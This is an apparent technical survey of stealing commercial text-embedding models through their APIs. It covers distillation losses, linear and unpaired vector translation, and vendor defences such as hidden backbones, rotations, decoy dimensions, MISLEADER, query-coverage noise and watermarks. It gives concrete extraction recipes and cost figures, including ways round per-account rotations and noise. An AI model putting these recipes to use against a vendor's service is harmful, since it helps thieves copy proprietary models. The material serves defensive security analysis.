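Some vendors mix distillation with ordinary contrastive training. Google built EmbeddingGemma, a downloadable 2025 model with 308 million weights, from Gemma 3 and trained it partly on vectors from Gemini Embedding. Jina AI's v5 text models are also distilled from larger models. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) uses the small v5 model to screen research papers and reports that the model accepts up to 32,768 tokens and returns 1,024 numbers. Because all these models were also trained on matched texts, their scores don't show how much of their quality came from the larger model.

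The copy doesn't have to imitate the vectors themselves. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), which presents a family of embedding models, describes a recipe in which the small model learns to reproduce the larger one's similarities between texts. In a typical version, the similarities between a query *i* and several passages become probabilities, *p* for the target and *q* for the copy:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\cos(t_i,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(t_i,t_k)/\tau}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{e^{\cos(s_i,s_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(s_i,s_k)/\tau}}$$

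$$L=\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The loss is zero when both models give the same probabilities, whatever coordinates they use. Their vectors can have different lengths, so the copy needs no extra layer to match the original's. A thief can compute every *p* from purchased vectors.

The thief model in the car example, which swapped the first and third numbers of every vector, would have a loss of zero. This method therefore suits a competitor, but not a customer who wants to keep an existing index.

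*Giga-Embeddings* points out that this kind of distillation also works from a mixture of experts to a dense network. The copy doesn't need to reproduce how the target assigns tokens to experts. A thief therefore doesn't need to know that the target is a mixture of experts, and hiding this doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

### Voyage's shared coordinates

Voyage AI's fourth series shows that models with different architectures can produce compatible vectors. The largest model is a mixture of experts, while the free voyage-4-nano is a dense network. Voyage had access to the weights of both, so its success doesn't prove that an outsider could do as well.

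The free model, voyage-4-nano, removes much of the work of copying the large model. An outsider would normally have to train a public backbone, starting with an untrained last layer, to produce vectors in the target's embedding space. Voyage-4-nano already produces vectors in that space, so the outsider could buy vectors from the large model and train nano only to close the remaining gap, without learning which backbone the large model came from.

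If nano is too small for that, the thief could still use it to generate preliminary training data. They could run it on hundreds of millions of texts on their own hardware and train a bigger public network on the results. That network would learn the right coordinates without any API fees, but it would also learn nano's mistakes. The thief could then finish the training with a smaller number of vectors from the paid model.

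A vendor that publishes a compatible model therefore gives up much of the protection that a secret backbone could provide for its index.

### Translating vectors with a linear map

Instead of training a network, a thief can take an existing embedding model and translate its vectors into the target's coordinates. Suppose the thief's model gives text *i* the vector *xᵢ* and the target gives it *tᵢ*. The thief looks for a table of weights *W* that turns one into the other with the smallest total error:

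$$\min_W\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Wx_i-t_i\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

The number λ is small and keeps the weights from growing too large when there are few pairs or much noise. If the vectors *xᵢ* are the rows of a matrix *X* and the *tᵢ* are the rows of *T*, the solution is

$$W=T^{\top}X\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. An ordinary computer can calculate this in seconds.

The copy with swapped numbers shows how this works. Its vector for the motorist's query is (0, 0.6, 0.8), while the target's is (0.8, 0.6, 0). With enough pairs and a very small λ, the formula gives almost exactly

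$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&1&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the numbers back. The translated query scores 0.96 with the battery passage on the target's index and 0.36 with the bread passage, so the motorist gets the right answer again.

If the thief's vectors have 1,024 numbers, the thief needs at least 1,024 pairs to determine *W* without relying on λ, and more to average out noise. At 74 tokens per text, 10,000 pairs would cost about 10 cents with OpenAI's larger model. The thief doesn't need to know the target's backbone, tokenizer or even width.

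Other attacks already use such maps to recover texts from stolen vectors, and *Embedding Inference Attack* describes two of them. ALGEN maps the victim's vectors into the attacker's coordinates, where a text generator trained on the attacker's own vectors can turn them back into words. Zero2Text maps the attacker's vectors into the victim's coordinates to pick the closest of its guesses at the hidden text, and it updates the map as it sends more queries.

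Real models differ by more than a change of coordinates, so translating between them with a linear map leaves an error. Translation keeps the network frozen. The Waterloo group's method also ends with a linear layer, but it trains the rest of the network at the same time, so the network can change what it represents.

Freezing the models appears to affect which loss works. Vujanic and Rückstieß discuss a 2025 study in which Yoon and Arik trained a small multi-layer network to translate between two frozen embedding models. Yoon and Arik found that fitting the vectors was not enough and added further terms to the loss. LEAF worked with the simple distance loss, and Vujanic and Rückstieß believe this is because they trained the whole copy.

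### Translation without pairs

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) shows that vectors can be translated between models even when there is no text for which both models' vectors are known. Its method, vec2vec, starts with two sets of vectors, produced by different models from different texts, and trains a pair of translators that work through a common intermediate space.

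In one part of the training, a second network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator is trained to produce vectors that the second network classifies as real. With this training alone, the translator could still turn the vector of a text about cars into a realistic vector for a text about bread. The training therefore also requires that a vector translated to the other space and back be nearly unchanged, and that the vectors of texts that were close together stay close together after translation.

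The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the target's real ones. In the best cases, the method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without error. It worked between models with different architectures, sizes and training data. Jha and colleagues take this as evidence that embedding models arrange meaning in similar ways whatever network they start from. If so, it would help explain why a copy with a different architecture can learn a target's vectors so well.

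However, the method is of little use to a thief who wants to copy a model. Anyone with access to the API can make as many pairs as they like for a few cents, and translation is more reliable with pairs. Working without pairs mainly helps someone who has obtained a company's database of vectors but can't query the model that produced them.

### The limits of translation

Translation can raise a model's fidelity, but it can't add information that the model's vectors lack. For example, a model that ignores capital letters gives "Turkey exports" and "turkey exports" the same vector, so any translator, linear or not, gives both texts the same result.

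Translation may also leave standalone quality exactly where it was. If *W* only rotates or reflects the vectors, then *WᵀW* is the identity matrix, and for any query *x* and passage *y*

$$(Wx)\cdot(Wy)=x^{\top}W^{\top}W\,y=x\cdot y$$

Every similarity stays the same, so the thief's search engine returns the same passages in the same order. A general linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the ranking and may improve it if the thief can learn from the target's vectors which directions matter. But it can only reweight distinctions that the thief's model already makes.

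A competitor therefore gains little from translation, because it won't make a weak public model good enough to sell, and the competitor could sell a good one without it. A customer with an existing index gains more, because the passages keep the target's vectors and only the queries depend on the weaker model. The customer would have to test whether the remaining error is small enough for their documents.

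Translation could also be the first step in making a full copy. The thief could start from a strong public embedding model, calculate *W*, and then train the whole network on more purchased vectors. That model might come from a different family than the target, but it would already be trained for search, which the vendor's own backbone usually isn't before fine-tuning.

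## Ways to hide or randomise the backbone, and what they cost

Tamber and colleagues advise vendors to use a backbone that outsiders can't guess, but they don't explain how to get one or what it would cost. A vendor has at least seven options:

- withdraw the tokenizer and count tokens for customers
- start from an obscure public model
- train a public model further before fine-tuning it
- train a backbone privately from random weights
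- reorder the network's neurons
- rotate the output vectors by a secret matrix
- add decoy dimensions to the vectors

Only private training from random weights reliably keeps the starting weights from a thief, and it can cost from under a thousand dollars to several million. The last three options are almost free, but they barely hinder a thief who trains on the outputs.

### Withdrawing the tokenizer

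A vendor that withdraws its tokenizer has to give customers another way to predict their bills. Charging by the character would avoid returning the token counts that identify a public tokenizer, which a counting service would still return. Voyage AI already bills images by size, counting every 560 pixels as one token. Its text tokenizers average five characters per token, so a price of 13 cents per million tokens would become about 2.6 cents per million characters.

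The vendor would also have to set its input limit in characters, because a limit in tokens leaks the same information. Customers could then split long documents without a tokenizer. But Japanese text uses more tokens per character than English, so a single price per character would overcharge some customers and undercharge others. The change would hide only the tokenizer, so a thief could still try out likely backbones.

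### Choosing an obscure public model

Hugging Face offers more than a million models, but the best public embedding models are built on a few backbones. In spring 2026, Microsoft's largest Harrier model ranked first on the multilingual MTEB, and a smaller Harrier model ranked tenth. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* lists the top ten. In *Microsoft Open Sources Harrier Embeddings Family*, ypyl (2026) traces the larger model to Google's Gemma 3 and the smaller one to Qwen 3.

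The list also includes Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen3. The entries for Octen-Embedding-8B and F2LLM-v2-8B don't include a backbone, but both models have the same vector length and rounded number of weights as Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so they probably share its backbone. Only Google's entry is known to have a private backbone.

Earlier and later leaders also started from well-known models. *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* (2025) reports that an NVIDIA model ranked first in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Embed-8B-BF16* (2026), which has a Mistral backbone, led the search benchmark RTEB in July 2026. If a vendor avoided all these families, its backbone would be harder to guess, but its product would probably be worse.

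Some licences also prevent a vendor from hiding the base model. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires a company that offers a service containing the model to display "Built with Llama" prominently. If the company fine-tunes the model, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". Google's terms for Gemma 3 also cover hosted services and require the vendor to pass on Google's restrictions to its users.

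The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers Qwen3 and NVIDIA's Mistral backbone, is more lenient. It requires notices only when a company passes on copies of the model, so a vendor that keeps it on its own servers doesn't have to name the model. A vendor that also gives away a small version, as Voyage does, has to include the original notices.

### Training a public model further

A vendor can train a public model further on its own text before fine-tuning it for search. A thief who starts from the public weights then has to make up for both rounds of training, but if their combined change to the weights is small, the guarantee about the thief's first training step still holds. The extra training removes the thief's advantage only if it moves the weights so far that the linear approximation fails. Nobody appears to have measured how far that is for an embedding model.

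The vendor can also alter the network. NVIDIA changed its Mistral backbone, which normally processes text from left to right, so that each token's vector also reflects the tokens after it. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes smaller models that NVIDIA made by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Recognising the original model is less useful after such changes, as with voyage-4-nano, and they add no cost if the vendor makes them anyway to improve the model or run it more cheaply.

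### Training a backbone from random weights

The cost of private training depends mainly on the size of the network and the amount of text. Training a network with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. The estimates below assume that an A100 graphics card runs at 40% of its maximum speed and rents for $1.30 an hour.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | A100 hours | Cost |
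|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, with Google's 2018 recipe | 340 million | 130 billion | 590 | $770 |
| ModernBERT large, an updated BERT from 2024 | 395 million | 2 trillion | 10,500 | $14,000 |
| A network like Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 3.8 million | $5 million |
| Further training of an 8-billion-weight model | 8 billion | 10 billion | 1,070 | $1,400 |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed runs, which could cost more than the computing. Newer chips do the same work for less.

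A vendor limited to a small backbone would lose quality. Microsoft's *harrier-oss-v1* models score 66.5 on MTEB with 270 million weights, 69.0 with 600 million and 74.3 with 27 billion. The three don't all share a backbone family, so size may not explain the whole difference. *Bekko Embedding* (2026), an article about very small embedding models, also recommends the larger models to anyone whose hardware can run them fast enough.

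Competitors can use strong public backbones for free. Xie reports that the largest OpenEmbed model, which started from Qwen3.5, beat the published results of Google's, Amazon's and Voyage's services on two benchmarks that involve images.

Google and Cohere have already paid to train their own language models, so using a private backbone adds little cost. A smaller vendor would have to spend millions to get the same protection without losing quality.

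### Reordering the neurons

A vendor could shuffle the neurons within each layer, together with their connections, so that the weights no longer line up with those of the public model. Suppose one layer computes σ(*Ax*), where σ acts on each number separately, and the next multiplies the result by *B*. Shuffling the neurons with a permutation matrix *P* gives

$$B P^{\top}\sigma(PAx)=B P^{\top}P\,\sigma(Ax)=B\,\sigma(Ax)$$

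Swapping two neurons together with their weights in the next layer doesn't change the output for any input. For example, if the neurons produce 3 and 5 and the next layer weights them by 2 and 1, the result is 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 = 11. After the swap, it is 1 × 5 + 2 × 3, which is also 11.

A thief who buys vectors therefore gets exactly the same training data as before and makes the same copy. Shuffling doesn't remove the advantage of a matched backbone either. The finished model's weights may be far from the public ones, but the unshuffled version would give the same outputs and is still close to them, so the thief's training moves towards that version. Shuffling could mislead only someone who had the weights and wanted to compare them with a public model's.

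### Rotating the vectors

A secret rotation matrix *Q* does change the outputs. It preserves lengths and angles, so customers' searches work as before. But the thief's copy ends in a learnable linear layer, *s* = *Wh*. If *W* was the best layer for the original vectors, then *QW* is just as good for the rotated ones:

$$\cos(Qt,\,QWh)=\cos(t,\,Wh)$$

The thief learns *QW* directly without needing to know about the rotation. A thief who uses a matched backbone without an extra layer would notice a difference, but could add that layer. The rotation has no effect on training a copy to match similarities, as *Giga-Embeddings* does.

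*WET* (2024) describes a method for proving theft that relies on the thief learning a secret matrix. The vendor multiplies every vector by this matrix before sending it. To test a suspicious model, the vendor applies the inverse transformation to that model's vectors and checks whether the results match the vendor's original vectors.

A vendor could rotate each customer's vectors differently, so that a thief can't simply combine vectors from several accounts. This would also stop customers from sharing indexes and make vectors that others have published harder to use. But a thief can send the same texts from two accounts and calculate a linear map between the results.

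### Adding decoy dimensions

Decoy dimensions can hide the width of the network from someone who measures the rank of its vectors. Constant decoys are easy to spot. The vendor could instead use a secret key to generate a different, random-looking decoy vector *n* for each text, and return

$$t'=\big(\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\,t,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,n\big)$$

where ε is the share of the squared length that the decoys take up. A thief can't predict *n*, so the copy that minimises the cosine loss puts zeros in those positions and the right direction in the rest. The decoys lower the copy's measured fidelity, but the thief loses nothing useful.

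The decoys don't harm customers' searches much. The similarity of two texts becomes (1 − ε) times its original value, plus a random error that is typically about 0.003 with 1,000 decoys and ε = 0.1. But that many decoys add four terabytes to an index of a billion vectors if each number takes four bytes.

### MISLEADER

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, replace a vendor's classifier with three networks of different architectures. They train each network against a simulated thief:

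$$\min_d\max_s\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(t(x),d(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(s(\tilde x),d(\tilde x))\big]$$

In this formula, *t* is the original classifier, *d* is the network that replaces it and *s* is the simulated copy. x̃ is a cropped, flipped or recoloured training picture. The first term keeps *d* close to *t*, the second pushes *d* towards answers that are hard for *s* to fit, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training alternates between improving *s* and changing *d*. The service then averages the probabilities from a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a DenseNet-121.

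The table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of copies of a ResNet-34 classifier when the thief used a generator to create its query images.

| Copy's architecture | Probabilities, no defence | Probabilities, MISLEADER | Labels only, no defence | Labels only, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 87.4% | 40.7% | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 75.2% | 39.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 73.9% | 31.7% | 68.9% | 60.4% |

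When the thief used real pictures, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.4% to 54.9%. The service's accuracy for ordinary customers rose slightly, from 94.9% to 95.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also copied each of the three defence networks separately. The copy was most accurate when its architecture matched the network's, even though each network had trained against a simulated thief with the same architecture, which should have made a matching copy harder. But the thief in this test used only generated pictures, whereas an embedding thief has plenty of real text and a pretrained backbone. In the classifier experiments where the thief had similar advantages, matching the architecture helped much less.

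Cheng and colleagues tested only image classifiers. A classifier can change its probabilities a lot without changing the winning category, so it can mislead a thief without hurting customers. An embedding service is much less able to do this, because customers use the whole vector and any change to the angles between vectors can affect their rankings. Running three networks also takes about three times as much computing as running one, if they are the same size.

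Mixing architectures may not make vectors much harder to copy. Tamber and colleagues joined vectors from Cohere and OpenAI models, which probably have different backbones. In the published version of their paper, a BERT large copy of the joined vectors kept 92% of their search score on six test sets, compared with 96% for a copy of Cohere alone and 91% for a copy of OpenAI alone.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which discusses MISLEADER among other defences, warns that the assumptions behind existing defences don't carry over directly to text queries.

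### Noise and watermarks

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, leave the backbone alone and worsen the answers for customers whose queries cover too much of the vector space. They divide the space into 4,096 regions and track the share *E* that each customer's vectors have reached. With their settings, the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=10^{-6}\,\big(10^{7.5E}-1\big)$$

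which is 0.0002 at 30% coverage and 1 at 80%. In a test on image encoders, this lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries from 68% to 12%, while an ordinary customer's accuracy fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%. Splitting the queries between two accounts raised the copy's accuracy to 40%. This is a much larger measured effect than anyone has shown for hiding a backbone. But a legitimate customer who indexes millions of varied web pages would look just like a thief, and Ren and colleagues have developed an attack that recovers clean vectors from distorted ones.

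Watermarks help a vendor prove copying but don't prevent it, as *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out. The vendor hides a signal in its vectors, and a copy trained on them inherits it. *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) requires that the signal barely alter the vectors, survive attempts to remove it and rarely flag a model that wasn't copied. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the signal should be hard for attackers to detect. A watermark can work even if everyone knows the backbone. It is more useful against a competitor who sells access to a copy than against a customer who runs one privately, because the vendor has to query the copy to find the signal.

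### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A good key is chosen from a huge number of possibilities and is easy to change. The name of a public backbone has neither property. If there are 20 plausible candidates, the name contains about 4.3 bits of secret information (log₂ 20), compared with 128 or more for a modern cipher key.

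Privately trained starting weights are much more like a key, because no thief could guess them. Unlike the key to a good cipher, though, they aren't essential to the thief, who can still make a good copy without them.

One can reply that a secret doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, because it may still raise the attacker's costs. The increase is limited, though. With *N* candidates and a cost of *c* to test each one, a thief can either search for the backbone or do without it and pay *E* for extra queries and training, so

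$$\text{extra cost}\le\min(Nc,\,E)$$

By the estimate used above, one pass through 100,000 short texts with an 8-billion-weight model costs about $1, so ten passes with each of 20 candidate backbones would cost about $200. That makes it reasonable for a vendor to stay silent about its backbone if silence has no drawbacks, but not to accept a worse model for secrecy. The case for secrecy is stronger against customers who want to reuse an index, because more queries may not fully make up for a mismatched backbone.

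### After a leak

The name of a backbone can leak through an employee, a licence notice or a stray tag on a download page. The company can't then replace the backbone as easily as it could change a leaked password, because a new embedding model normally produces vectors that don't work with the old index. Vercel, which gives developers access to models from many vendors, tells customers to embed everything again when they move from Voyage 3 to Voyage 4.

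Re-embedding a billion short passages would cost a customer about $5,900 at the price of Cohere's Embed 5 Fast, 8 cents per million tokens. A billion documents of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80,000. The customer also has to rebuild the index, and can't re-embed anything without the original texts.

A vendor could avoid this by training a new backbone to reproduce the old vectors. Oldridge reports that NVIDIA did something similar when it added image search to its models without changing their text vectors. But the leaked name would still help a thief, because the new model's outputs would still resemble those of a fine-tuned version of a backbone the thief can download. To make the name useless, the vendor would have to change the vectors, and every customer would then have to embed everything again.
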